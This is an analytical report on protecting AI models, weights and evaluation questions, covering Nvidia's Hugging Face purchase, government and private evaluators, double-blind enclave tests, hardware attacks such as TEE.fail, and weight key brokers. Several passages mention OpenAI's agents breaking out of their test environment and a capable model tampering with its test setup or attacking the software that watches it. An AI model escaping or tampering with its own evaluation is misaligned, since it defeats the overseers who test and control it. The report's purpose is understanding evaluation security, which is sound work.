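Nvidia promised that Hugging Face will remain open to the whole industry, support models from every developer, work with competing chips and clouds, and not require anyone to use Nvidia's hardware to build or deploy through it. These commitments all concern openness, and the announcement includes none about private repositories or usage records, whereas Scale at least promised to keep Meta out of its customers' files. Hugging Face's existing customer agreements may cover some of this, but they were written for a company that a chipmaker did not own.

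Usage records could be valuable to Nvidia even if it never opened a private file. Naveen Chhabra, an analyst at Forrester, told SiliconANGLE that Nvidia would see which models were becoming popular and which datasets customers were downloading, weeks before the technology press did. Hugging Face already publishes download counts, so competitors can see part of this, but not which company downloaded what.

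The promise of openness is easy to check. Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026) proposes checking, a year after closing, whether people can still upload, download and run models built for AMD or Intel chips on equal terms. Nvidia could pass much of that test and still gain an advantage, such as by making models run fastest on its own hardware, as commenters quoted by The Indian Express suggested. Customers have no similar way to find out whether someone at Nvidia has read their files.

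The commitments look hard to enforce. Three of them appear in a filing that Nvidia made to the US securities regulator. Nvidia could face legal action if the filing misled investors, but it is not a contract with Hugging Face's users, and a company can sincerely promise something and later change its mind. Inside the Suits attributes the fourth commitment, on hardware, to Huang's personal account, though Nvidia's announcement also includes it. Huang's resignation on 11 November called the value of an executive's word into question, and Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* reported worries that his successor might care less about open models. The board reinstated him on 23 November, according to Orton's *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (2026).

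A competition authority could make the promises binding by demanding them as a condition of the sale. *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV, cites two unnamed sources who say the US Justice Department has asked whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI and how Nvidia might use it to harm competitors. The department has also examined Nvidia's 2025 purchase of SchedMD, whose open-source software helps run supercomputers. That deal raised similar fears about access, and Nvidia made a similar promise in response. The inquiries may lead to nothing, and any conditions would more naturally protect competing chips than the secrecy of customers' files.

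### Staying, encrypting or leaving

The sale had not closed by mid-November, and Nvidia expects to complete it in the first half of 2027. Customers therefore have some months to decide what to leave on the platform, unlike Scale's customers when Meta bought its stake.

| Option | What the platform's owner could still learn | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Stay as before | The contents of every file, and who uses it | Nothing immediately |
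| Encrypt before uploading | File sizes, dates of changes and who downloads | Search, previews and running the model on the platform |
| Host private files elsewhere | Which public models the user downloads | Convenience, and money for servers and security staff |

Staying on Hugging Face makes sense for someone who publishes open models and keeps nothing confidential there. For a chip designer or the owner of a private test set, encryption is an easy improvement if the platform only has to store the file. If the platform also has to run the model, encryption of this kind is useless, and the customer would need an enclave or its own computers. A customer that hosts its own files keeps them away from Nvidia, but a small organisation may be worse than Hugging Face at stopping intruders. Neither encryption nor self-hosting removes the unencrypted copies that Hugging Face already holds.

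The day after the announcement, The Indian Express predicted that chip companies might become less willing to rely on Hugging Face. It compared the deal to SpaceX's purchase of the company behind Cursor, a coding tool. After that purchase, OpenAI said it would withdraw its models from Cursor because it could not be sure the new owner would respect its contract. OpenAI's response shows that AI companies act on such fears, but it is not evidence that anyone has left Hugging Face. Departures may be hard to see from outside, because a company can move its private files elsewhere and leave its public models where they are.

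## State institutes and private evaluators with access to rival companies' models

The institutes and firms that test AI models usually hold much less than Hugging Face, which stores whatever its customers upload. They examine unreleased models from several competing developers, but the models normally stay on the developers' servers. The evaluator keeps a record of its questions, the model's answers and the weaknesses it found. That record is still worth stealing, because a rival could learn from it what an unreleased model can do, or an attacker could learn how to get past the model's safeguards.

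### What evaluators receive

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study from the British defence institute RUSI, distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator sends prompts and reads the replies. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as the probability of each token, or lets the evaluator train the model further on its own data. White-box access covers everything, including the weights, architecture and training data.

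The UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Its American counterpart is a small office in the Commerce Department, until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that CAISI already had voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI when it announced expanded ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The office therefore has agreements with five direct competitors. Among private evaluators, METR measures what models can do on long tasks, Apollo Research looks for models that covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend, and Irregular specialises in cybersecurity.

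| Evaluator | Why developers give it access | What is public about the access | Does it get closed weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary cooperation | 30 models in two years | No public sign of it |
| CAISI (US) | Voluntary agreements | Tests some models before release | No public sign of it |
| METR | The developer's permission | Tests OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release | No public sign of it |
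| US National Security Agency (NSA) | A voluntary framework from 2026 | Up to 30 days' early access; full terms unpublished | Possibly, if a model runs on government computers |
| European Commission | Legal power under the EU AI Act | May request access through an API or other technical means | Possibly; the Act does not rule it out |

The public record is incomplete, and an institute could hold weights under an unpublished agreement. But developers have little reason to hand over their weights for a voluntary test.

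Developers also decide how much a voluntary evaluator sees. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that its members bring in outside assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results, and that outsiders sometimes cannot repeat a company's tests because the tests depend on infrastructure the company cannot share securely. Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI go further and commit to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access", including to model internals and to versions without safeguards where appropriate. But Hurel and colleagues point out that no one has settled what "sufficient access" means in practice.

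METR receives computing credits from the laboratories it works with, which raises the same doubt as xAI's payment to Epoch.

### What happens to the records, and to the people

Little is public about how long evaluators keep their transcripts or who must pass a background check before reading them. Hurel and colleagues recommend retention rules for transcripts, security screening of staff, contractual duties to destroy data, and passwords that expire automatically when a test ends. Individual contracts may already include all of these measures. But no shared international standard existed when Hurel and colleagues wrote, so developers cannot easily tell whether an evaluator protects their records as well as a competitor's.

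Staff who change jobs are harder to control than files. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes an office that has lost people and had no permanent leader since its last director resigned. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement lasted a few months. The office gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, to pay for staff, tests and protecting what it knows about five competitors. Hatheway adds that nearly 70% of new AI doctorates go straight to industry, which pays salaries that universities cannot match. A government tester with the same skills would probably get similar offers, quite possibly from a rival of a company whose model they had tested.

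There are no public figures on how often this happens. A contract can forbid a former evaluator from using what they learned, but enforcing it would have the same problem as Scale's promise about Alexandr Wang.

### RUSI's matrix of access and risk

Hurel and colleagues tried to work out which kinds of access are dangerous in which ways. They ran three online workshops between October and December 2025 and consulted individual experts, 39 people in all. From these they drew up seven categories of risk:

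- theft of the model;
- reconstruction of its capabilities from knowledge of how the developer built it;
- tampering with the model;
- bypassing its safeguards;
- accidental exposure;
- stolen credentials;
- access that continues after it should have ended.

According to the paper, these risks could lead to a model being used as a weapon. A matrix rates each kind of access against each risk. The summary lists six kinds of access, but the matrix has eight rows, partly because it separates training data from test results.

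A rating is high when the access is a primary means of attack and the attack would be much harder without it. It is medium when the access helps but isn't the main means, and low when the access contributes indirectly.

The matrix rates the risk of theft as medium when an evaluator can only query the model. The evaluator could send many prompts, save the answers and train another model to imitate them, a technique called distillation. The developer may struggle to notice, because evaluators have a legitimate reason to send thousands of strange prompts. A test of 5,000 questions, run ten times, leaves the evaluator with 50,000 answers, which could teach a smaller model some of the original's skills but would not reproduce the original. Distillation also doesn't require an evaluator's access. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have distilled OpenAI's models through the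 ordinary API.

Medium therefore seems right for a model that is already on sale. It looks too low for an unreleased model, because ordinary customers cannot query it and the evaluator's account may be the only way to access it.

The matrix rates the risk of theft as high when an evaluator can read the model's internals. If those internals include the weights, a single successful theft gives the thief an exact working copy. Meta's LLaMA leaked this way in 2023. Meta had given the model to approved outside researchers without restricting what they could do with the files, and the full model ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

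But this row of the matrix also covers evaluators who see only a few selected activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while producing an answer. Someone who reads these on the developer's server cannot copy the weights. A cautious developer could refuse this fairly safe request because it shares a rating with a dangerous one.

The ratings are expert judgements rather than measurements. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative, and some of the threats are hypothetical. Google supported the project and frontier laboratories took part in the workshops, so developers' worries may have had too much influence. However, the study recommends safeguards that would allow evaluators more access, so it does not read like an argument for keeping them out.

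A more serious bias is that every risk in the matrix is a risk to the model or its developer. None of the categories covers a developer copying an evaluator's questions. The recommended safeguards include logging the evaluator's sessions to guard against theft and reviewing its query patterns to guard against reconstruction. Both measures would protect the model, but they would also show the developer how the test works, which would worsen the evaluator's side of the mutual privacy problem.

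Hurel and colleagues also considered only human wrongdoing and error. They did not consider a model breaking out of its own test, and their workshops took place before OpenAI's agents did this in July 2026. They left out government regulators, so their ratings are of little use for judging a state as custodian, which has powers that a private evaluator lacks.

### Why a developer might prefer a government

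A government does not normally sell a competing model, so the Commerce Department has no obvious use for Google's plans, whereas Meta had one. Officials also face legal penalties beyond those for breach of contract. Under US law, a federal employee who discloses trade secrets without authorisation can go to prison for up to a year and must lose their job, even if they gained nothing from it.

The EU AI Act shows what a legal duty of custody can look like. Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model, either to judge compliance when a company's documents are not enough or to investigate risks on a European scale. The Commission can request access through an API or by other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million,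 whichever is higher. As adopted in 2024, the Act permits these fines from August 2026.

In return, Article 78 requires the authorities to protect trade secrets, request only strictly necessary data, keep it secure and delete it once they no longer need it. This is more than most voluntary evaluators have publicly promised. But authorities may exchange confidential information with one another, criminal law may oblige them to disclose it, and the Commission may share it with regulators outside the EU that have signed confidentiality agreements. Developers also cannot verify deletion by a ministry any better than deletion by a company.

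A developer's ownership also complicates the choice of custodian. For an American developer, the Commission and the British institute are foreign government bodies. A Chinese-owned developer that approached CAISI would be dealing with an office whose duties since 2025 include looking for back doors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI systems. Hostile states need a different custody arrangement, because neither side would accept the other's office as neutral.

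The examiner may also want to use the model. ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026) reports that the NSA, which both breaks into foreign computer networks and protects American ones, is seeking "access to all the models". Kosiba, the agency's deputy director, linked this both to the White House's testing programme and to acquiring and using better AI. Such an agency may have no product to sell, but a model that is good at hacking is useful to it in a way it would not be to a standards office.

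### How the American debate ended

In early May 2026, the New York Times reported that the White House was considering whether to review new AI models before their release. One option was to put the NSA, the White House cyber office and the director of national intelligence in charge. Anthropic had announced Mythos the month before, and the model's ability to find software flaws had alarmed the government.

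President Trump was due to sign an AI executive order on 21 May, with technology executives invited to the ceremony. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that Trump cancelled the signing after overnight pressure from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks. On 2 June, Trump signed a nearly identical version, Executive Order 14409.

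*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies two main changes. The government's early access fell from up to 90 days to up to 30, although some in the industry had wanted 14, and the Secretary of Commerce joined the list of people to consult. The NSA kept the more important role. Its director controls the classified decision about which models count as "covered frontier models", according to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026). Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) adds that the government can help a participating developer choose the "trusted partners" who get a covered model early, and that the order sets no criteria for this choice. The order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing.

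If the questions in the classified tests are secret, they cannot go to an ordinary commercial server. The developer would need government-approved computers, either its own or a cloud company's, or it would have to let the model run on the government's. ExecutiveGov lists a company-hosted service and deployment inside a government-controlled environment as possible forms of access. With the second, the weights could leave the developer's control. By late August the NSA had not confirmed that any developer had given it an unreleased model.

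Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department placed Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls, showing how much pressure the government could put behind a voluntary scheme. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes Anthropic's account that the directive suspended access by every foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, and that the company had to switch both models off for all customers to comply. An official told Axios that the government had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the models' release. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) puts the shutdown at 19 days.

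Two weeks after the export controls, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It launched the model more widely only after the administration approved in July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The think tank, which opposes Trump politically, fears that he could hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family had invested, but this scenario is hypothetical. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute shares part of this concern. In CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models*, he broadly welcomed the order but warned that the NSA director's discretion could let the government "weaponize" it against companies such as Anthropic, which was already in a legal dispute with the Pentagon.

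Besides leaks, a company in that position has to worry that an examiner could use its knowledge of a model's weaknesses to justify restricting the model. The developer may find it harder to dispute a classified finding than a public one. Anthropic did dispute the government's reason for the June restrictions, which was a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. It said the risks were no different from those of models already on the market, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

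The same episode showed that one state can shut out another's evaluators. The restriction applied to all foreign governments, including close allies, and its wording would have covered staff of the British institute. The White House finalised the new framework in August and declined to publish it. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear whether the framework itself prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

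The intelligence agencies emerged from the debate with most of the influence, though without the formal power to block releases. The NSA decides which models the framework covers. In October Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. CAISI, which has been renamed to include "Super Intelligence", has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the industry, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring it more money.

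A custodian should keep developers' assets secret but disclose its own rules, because when the rules are secret, a developer cannot tell whether its rivals are getting the same treatment.

### A shared private contractor

A private evaluator cannot impose export controls, and a developer that dislikes its conduct can stop hiring it. This reduces the risk to the developer but also makes the evaluator less independent. The Frontier Model Forum says few outside organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments, so competing developers tend to rely on the same ones.

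In 2026 Meta and Google both linked incidents to tests run with Irregular, so an error at one shared contractor reached several clients. Much of a contractor's efficiency comes from reusing its software and working habits across clients. A fault in them can therefore affect every client, even if the contractor never receives anybody's weights and keeps all its files separate. The pooling calculation for stolen weights omits this risk because it includes only the assets a custodian stores.

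Clients could reduce this risk by asking the contractor to tell all of them when something goes wrong at one. That conflicts with the confidentiality each client wants, although the contractor could warn the others about a faulty test set-up without naming the client or describing its model.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research had already done similar work on a small scale when they studied the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI.

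This arrangement brings the examiner to the asset, as would the proposal to place an international inspector in the developer's data centre. The weights stay where they are, which makes the arrangement much better for the developer than using TRUCE's neutral host. An embedded evaluator may also learn things a remote one would miss, such as how a model behaved during training or whether staff ignored a warning.

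The evaluator gives up more, because if it works on the host's network, the host can record which files it opens, which questions it asks and which answers it investigates further. Even without reading the questions, a host can learn much about the test procedure, and that was all Volkswagen needed to cheat on emissions tests. A developer could also unintentionally misuse this knowledge by fixing the faults it knows the evaluator looks for and leaving similar ones alone.

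An evaluator with staff embedded at both Anthropic and OpenAI could compare the two companies' precautions, but each company would worry about what those staff might reveal to the other. Using separate teams would reassure the companies but lose much of the benefit of comparison. The Associated Press notes that developers can limit independent evaluators' access and dispense with their evaluations, so a host company can also restrict what embedded staff see or send them home.

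A deadline may soon put some pressure on the companies. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech report on a meeting between AI companies and the US government, says the companies promised to hire external auditors by the end of 2026. An independent committee is due to meet by 31 January 2027 to judge whether they are keeping the voluntary agreement they signed in September.

An embedded evaluator could protect its best questions by holding them back until the model is released. While inside the company, it would use only tests it was willing to reveal. After release, it would run the rest through an ordinary customer account that the developer did not recognise. The developer's servers would still receive those questions, but the developer would have trouble picking them out from other traffic. However, the public would already be using the model by then. To use the questions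 before release and still keep them private, the evaluator would need a computer that the host cannot read, which is the idea behind an enclave pilot in which Singapore took part.

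## Double-blind evaluation: replacing the custodian with attested hardware

A test is double-blind if the evaluator cannot see the model's weights and the developer cannot see the questions. TRUCE's neutral host hides each owner's asset from the other, but the host is a third organisation that can see both. An enclave, whose contents the machine's operator cannot read, should make that third organisation unnecessary. AI developers and government institutes tried this in 2024 without any secret data, and in 2026 Google tried it with a proprietary model and other organisations' unpublished questions.

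### The 2024 rehearsal

OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes privacy software, ran the rehearsal with staff from Anthropic and the UK institute. GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset, CAMEL-bio, stood in for the institute's secret questions (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*).

Each organisation set up a server with its asset and a mock version, which had the same format but invented contents. A researcher could write the evaluation code using only the mock versions. The servers sent the real assets to the enclave only after both organisations had reviewed and signed the code. The enclave ran on a Microsoft cloud machine with an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100.

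The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. People spent nearly all of that time agreeing on what to run. Transferring the assets, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds, or about 4% of the total. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* reports that the run took "under two hours", which is consistent with these figures but misleading about where the time went.

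The rehearsal mainly tested that agreement, and it showed that a company and a government institute could jointly approve a computation and receive only its result. But they were reviewing a simple five-row test, and a real evaluation has far more code to agree on. Some participants also found that the process showed them too much technical detail. They wanted something like the padlock in a web browser, which lets people see that a connection is secure without reading certificates.

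The rehearsal used a public model and public questions, so there was nothing to steal and it could not show whether the protection would survive an attack. The outside researcher could also see the model's whole architecture, and Anthropic could read the institute's evaluation code. Neither exposure mattered in the rehearsal, but both could matter in a real test.

*Enabling External Scrutiny* nevertheless concluded that the foundational research problems had been solved and that companies could no longer use privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive excuses for refusing access. This was premature, because OpenMined's own report listed the exposed architecture as unfinished work and called for research on whether the timing of messages between processors in a large cluster could reveal something about the model. The think tank behind *Enabling External Scrutiny*, Georgetown's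 Center for Security and Emerging Technology, was an early backer of OpenMined's software.

### How a depositor checks an enclave

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a separate key, which it creates each time the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops.

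A genuine chip can still run software that doesn't do what its operator claims. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask et al., 2026) describes three mechanisms that together let a depositor find out what the enclave is running.

- **Measurement.** Each layer of software, from the firmware up to the application, takes a fingerprint of the next layer before handing over control. The chip signs the fingerprints in its attestation report.
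- **Reproducible builds.** A fingerprint shows that software is unchanged, but not what the software does. If anyone can rebuild it from public source code and get an identical file, they can match the fingerprint to code they have read. One honest person who finds and publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution.
- **Verification.** Each depositor checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with the expected ones. It also sends a random number that the report must contain, which stops anyone from replaying an old report.

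The report also contains a public key that the enclave created when it started. A depositor uses this key to set up an encrypted connection that ends inside that enclave, so an impostor cannot collect the assets by showing someone else's genuine report. In this design, nobody holds a separate key to the deposits, because each depositor sends its asset directly to the enclave.

The lowest layers, such as the processor's microcode, are closed source, so depositors have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Trask and colleagues argue that this is less dangerous than it sounds because every customer gets the same microcode, which makes it hard for a cloud operator to target one victim through it. Depositors can also reject microcode versions older than a minimum they choose.

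### Checking code that its owner wants to hide

These checks only work if both depositors can read the software. In an evaluation, the developer may want to hide its inference code and the evaluator its scoring code, so each could unknowingly approve a program that copies that party's asset.

Trask and colleagues propose letting each side redact the sensitive passages of its code. They argue that even a secret program consists of elementary operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, which are not secret. A tool called syft-restrict checks that the redacted passages use only operations from an agreed list, none of which can send data over a network. The evaluator then knows that the hidden part of the developer's code cannot send the questions anywhere, even without knowing exactly what the code computes.

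The results also have to leave the enclave, and they could leak secrets. An accuracy score reported to a hundredth of a percentage point has about 10,000 possible values, which is roughly 13 bits. The weights of a model with 7 billion parameters, at one byte each, come to 56 billion bits. Scoring code written to leak the weights would need about four billion such scores, but a single 7-gigabyte results file could contain them all. A developer therefore has to limit the size and format of the results as well as approve the code.

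### The 2026 pilot

Google announced the pilot on 27 August 2026. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, present it as a way to stop developers' models from seeing test questions in advance. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, fast model that Google had released in 2025. Two evaluators tested it, one after the other:

- AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, used questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark made by the industry consortium MLCommons. They covered chemical, biological and nuclear hazards, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime.
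- Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, which tried to get the model to produce content that would be harmful in Singapore.

The MLCommons questions came from a reserve that no model had processed. Outside suppliers had written them under strict non-disclosure terms, and MLCommons had not shared them widely, even within the groups that designed the benchmark. The pilot therefore involved secrets on both sides, unlike the 2024 rehearsal.

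The enclave was a Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor and a single Nvidia H100. OpenMined's software, PySyft, managed the uploads and approvals. Trask and colleagues describe the following procedure.

1. The two sides agree to run a test, and one of them rents the enclave. The renter can switch the enclave off but gets no other privilege.
2. Each side asks the enclave for its signed report and checks the fingerprints in it.
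3. If their programs have to fit together closely, the two sides exchange mock versions. For ordinary questions to a language model, they can simply agree on a standard interface.
4. Each side uploads its code and its asset through the encrypted connection. Software inside the enclave decrypts them.
5. Each side reviews the other's code, with any redactions, and sends its approval. The enclave runs nothing until it has both approvals.
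6. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to whichever side the two have agreed on, and shuts down.

Under this procedure, the assets enter the enclave before either side has approved the code that will use them. Until the code is approved, the depositors rely on PySyft to keep the assets idle. In 2024 the participants transferred the assets only after approval, which seems safer because a depositor that disliked the code could withdraw before uploading anything.

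AVERI encrypted the questions, decrypted the model's answers, and had its own staff judge them. MLCommons therefore still had to trust AVERI, an ordinary custodian, with its reserve questions. Google also had to rely on AVERI's judgements, and because it could see neither the questions nor the answers, it would have struggled to challenge a mistaken one. The errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems show that this is a practical concern even when everyone is honest. It would help if an auditor acceptable to both sides spot-checked the judgements.

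*Double Blind Evals* does not give the number of questions, the model's scores, the running time or the number of failed runs. Its figure for the enclave's overhead, less than 5%, comes from a 2023 Nvidia article, not from the pilot. The figure is plausible, since Rajore and colleagues measured about 1% for a language model on the same kind of processor. According to Trask and colleagues, the bottleneck was again human work, this time on legal agreements and code review. They don't say how many hours it took, which would be more useful than the overhead figure to an institute that wanted to repeat the pilot.

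The claim to be first is narrow, because MLCommons had already evaluated encrypted medical imaging models in the same Google product. The new evaluation was the first to combine one organisation's closed benchmark with another's commercial language model. Google describes the model, Flash-Lite, as "frontier class", though it is a modest example of that class.

A larger model would need more than one processor. The H100 in the pilot has 80 gigabytes of memory. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up 1,000 gigabytes, so they alone would need 13 such processors. The connections between the processors would also need encryption, and the developer would face the timing leaks that OpenMined warned about in 2024. Trask and colleagues name a multi-machine version as their next milestone.

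### Where the pilot fell short of the design

Trask and colleagues openly list the ways in which the pilot did less than their design promises.

The most serious one involves Google's code. Gemini's inference software uses proprietary components, and replacing them with open-source ones would have taken more engineering than the project could take on. As a result, nobody outside Google could inspect all of the code or confine it to the agreed list of operations. AVERI knew about this and accepted it. The paper does not mention whether Singapore's institute did too.

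This weakens the main argument that the evaluator's questions stay secret. Hidden code is safe if it cannot send data out, but part of Google's code was both hidden and exempt from that restriction. Google's model server received the questions over a local channel, which connects programs on the same machine, but using this channel doesn't stop a program from opening another one. Other controls in the enclave may have prevented this, but an evaluator that could not read all of the code still had to trust Google not to have built in a way around them.

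The other two shortfalls concern verification. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and get an identical copy, because Google's build process uses private signing keys. They could read its source code and compare its fingerprint with one that Google publishes, and an outside party had validated the build process. This is respectable evidence, but it does not let a suspicious evaluator check for itself. The design lets each participant verify the attestation report without a central service, but the pilot relied on Google's services to sign and verify it.

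Isaac and colleagues mention none of this in the announcement. They write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", and OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* makes the same claim about the prompts and responses. Both statements are fair if Google's software behaved as intended. The design was meant to let the evaluators verify that it did, but they could not fully do so.

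### Google as developer, cloud operator and verifier

An ordinary cloud customer uses an enclave to keep its data from the cloud company. In the pilot, the cloud company also owned the model, so AVERI and Singapore wanted to hide their questions from it.

*Double Blind Evals* comes closest to addressing this when it discusses the attestation services, which it says put Google "in the verification path" and increase the trust placed in it. It does not address the more general problem, which is that Google also develops models and could use a customer's test questions to improve their scores, though Google Cloud would ordinarily have no use for the questions and much to lose from stealing them. Google DeepMind and Google Cloud are separate parts of the company, and internal rules may well keep them apart, but evaluators cannot check those rules. Scale's customers were in a similar position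 when Scale promised to keep Meta away from their files.

Google's ownership of the cloud also made the test easier for Google, because its weights moved from one set of Google computers to another. The enclave kept the weights from the evaluators, but an API would have done that too. The pilot is therefore no evidence that a frontier laboratory would send its weights to hardware in somebody else's building, which a common custodian would require. AVERI and Singapore gained some protection for their questions that an ordinary API test would not have given them, but most of that protection depended on Google.

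Most of the people who have described the pilot took part in it. *Double Blind Evals* has 30 authors, 15 of whom list Google as an affiliation, and the lead author lists both Google and OpenMined. The other 15 belong to OpenMined or to the organisations that supplied or ran the tests. OpenMined also thanks Google, among others, for early funding and support. The paper is frank about its limits, which counts in its favour, but an outside security team that tried to extract the questions would provide better evidence than the participants can.

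Much of this can be fixed. The enclave could run on a cloud that belongs to neither depositor, and the evaluator could check the chip's signature itself. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* points out that anyone can operate an attestation service, although whoever relies on it must trust the operator. But the main alternatives to Google's cloud belong to Amazon and Microsoft, which compete with Google in AI, so Google would have to accept the kind of risk it asked AVERI to accept.

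### Things a signed report does not cover

An attestation report describes the software in the enclave but doesn't show that the weights are those of the model the developer sells. *Enabling External Scrutiny* lists protection against a switched model among possible future features. In the meantime, an evaluator could put some questions it doesn't need to keep secret to both the enclave and the public product and compare the answers. Small differences could arise because developers update their products and models often answer the same question in different ways, but a large difference in safety would be hard to attribute to either cause.

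The report also describes each layer of software at the moment it loads. Trask and colleagues give the example of an administrator who logs in and changes the code after the enclave has issued its report. To prevent this, the enclave needs an operating system without remote login, keyboard or screen.

They seem to forget the example when they speculate about testing models that are good at hacking. They write that if such a model tampered with its test environment, the fingerprint would no longer match and the enclave would halt immediately. But a fingerprint taken at loading would not change if a program later altered something in memory. The halt would need additional software that keeps checking for changes, and a capable model might attack that software too. OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment in July 2026, so an evaluator should want to see the halt demonstrated before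 relying on it.

### Attacks by someone who can touch the machine

Enclaves have a history of security flaws. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* cites attacks that inferred secrets from a processor's internal behaviour and attacks that deliberately induced faults. It argues that fixing such flaws has made processor enclaves more mature, but enclaves on AI chips were still in public beta at the time of the rehearsal.

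Research published in 2025 is more troubling for double-blind tests because it targeted the same Intel and AMD technologies that the two trials used. In October, a team including researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University announced an attack called TEE.fail. Using a device that cost less than $1,000, they observed encrypted traffic between a server's processor and its memory and recovered secret keys from it, including keys that sign attestation reports. They also showed that someone with stolen keys could bypass the protection on Nvidia's AI chips. Shortly before, a team including researchers from KU Leuven had used a board that cost about $50 to defeat the protection on servers with an older type of memory.

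These attacks require physical access to the server, and TEE.fail also requires administrator rights on it. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to withstand physical attacks of this kind. That is a reasonable answer for most customers of a large cloud company, since strangers cannot walk into the data centre and open a server. It is much less reassuring for an evaluator whose questions are on the developer's own cloud, because the developer's staff control the building and the machines.

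The 2026 paper understates this risk. Trask and colleagues write that a cloud company could not recover the data even by physically inspecting the memory, and would need the manufacturer's help to break the enclave's guarantees. The 2025 attacks suggest that a skilled, determined operator might break them alone. Nobody has presented evidence that Google or any other cloud company has done this to a customer. It would take deliberate work by several people, and exposure would be ruinous for a business that sells secure computing.

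A stolen signing key is worse than a single stolen file because an attacker can use it to sign false reports that an ordinary computer is an enclave. A depositor would check the signature, find it valid, and send its asset to a machine that the attacker can read. The manufacturer can revoke the key once it learns of the theft, but a careful thief would avoid raising suspicion.

### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

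Google's pilot left open how a developer could protect its weights on somebody else's computers. In September 2026, OPAQUE, which sells enclave-based computing, proposed an open standard for this called the Weight Custody Manifest. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* says the standard is meant for customers who insist on running a laboratory's model on infrastructure they control, such as a cloud within their own country. A contract can restrict what such a customer does with the weights, but the laboratory has no technical means of enforcing it.

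Under the standard, the developer sends encrypted weights and sets conditions for decrypting them. A separate service, the key broker, checks whether the customer's machine meets those conditions.

1. The program that will run the model asks the broker for a challenge that works only once.
2. The processor, and the AI chip if the conditions require it, produce attestation evidence that covers the challenge, the fingerprint of the running program and a key for secure delivery.
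3. The broker checks the certificates and signatures, whether anyone has revoked them, and whether the evidence is fresh.
4. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the decryption key so that only that program can open it. Otherwise it sends no key.

The developer can also withdraw access if the conditions change. This should stop the model from starting again, but it can't by itself remove the key from a program that is already running.

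The broker is a new central point of failure. If one company ran it for many developers, anyone who took control of it could release the keys to all their models, but would still need copies of the encrypted weights. An outage could also prevent customers from starting any of the models. A developer that ran its own broker would avoid pooling its keys with a competitor's, but could cut off a customer or an evaluator whenever it liked.

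Split custody could reduce both risks. Suppose the developer divided a key among three independent brokers, any two of which could release it together, and an attacker had a 5% chance per year of compromising each one. The chance of compromising at least two would be

$$3 \times 0.05^2 \times 0.95 + 0.05^3 \approx 0.007,$$

or 0.7%, against 5% for a single broker. The system would also keep working if one broker went offline. The figures are invented, and the benefit depends on the brokers being independent. If all three ran the same faulty software, splitting the key would barely help.

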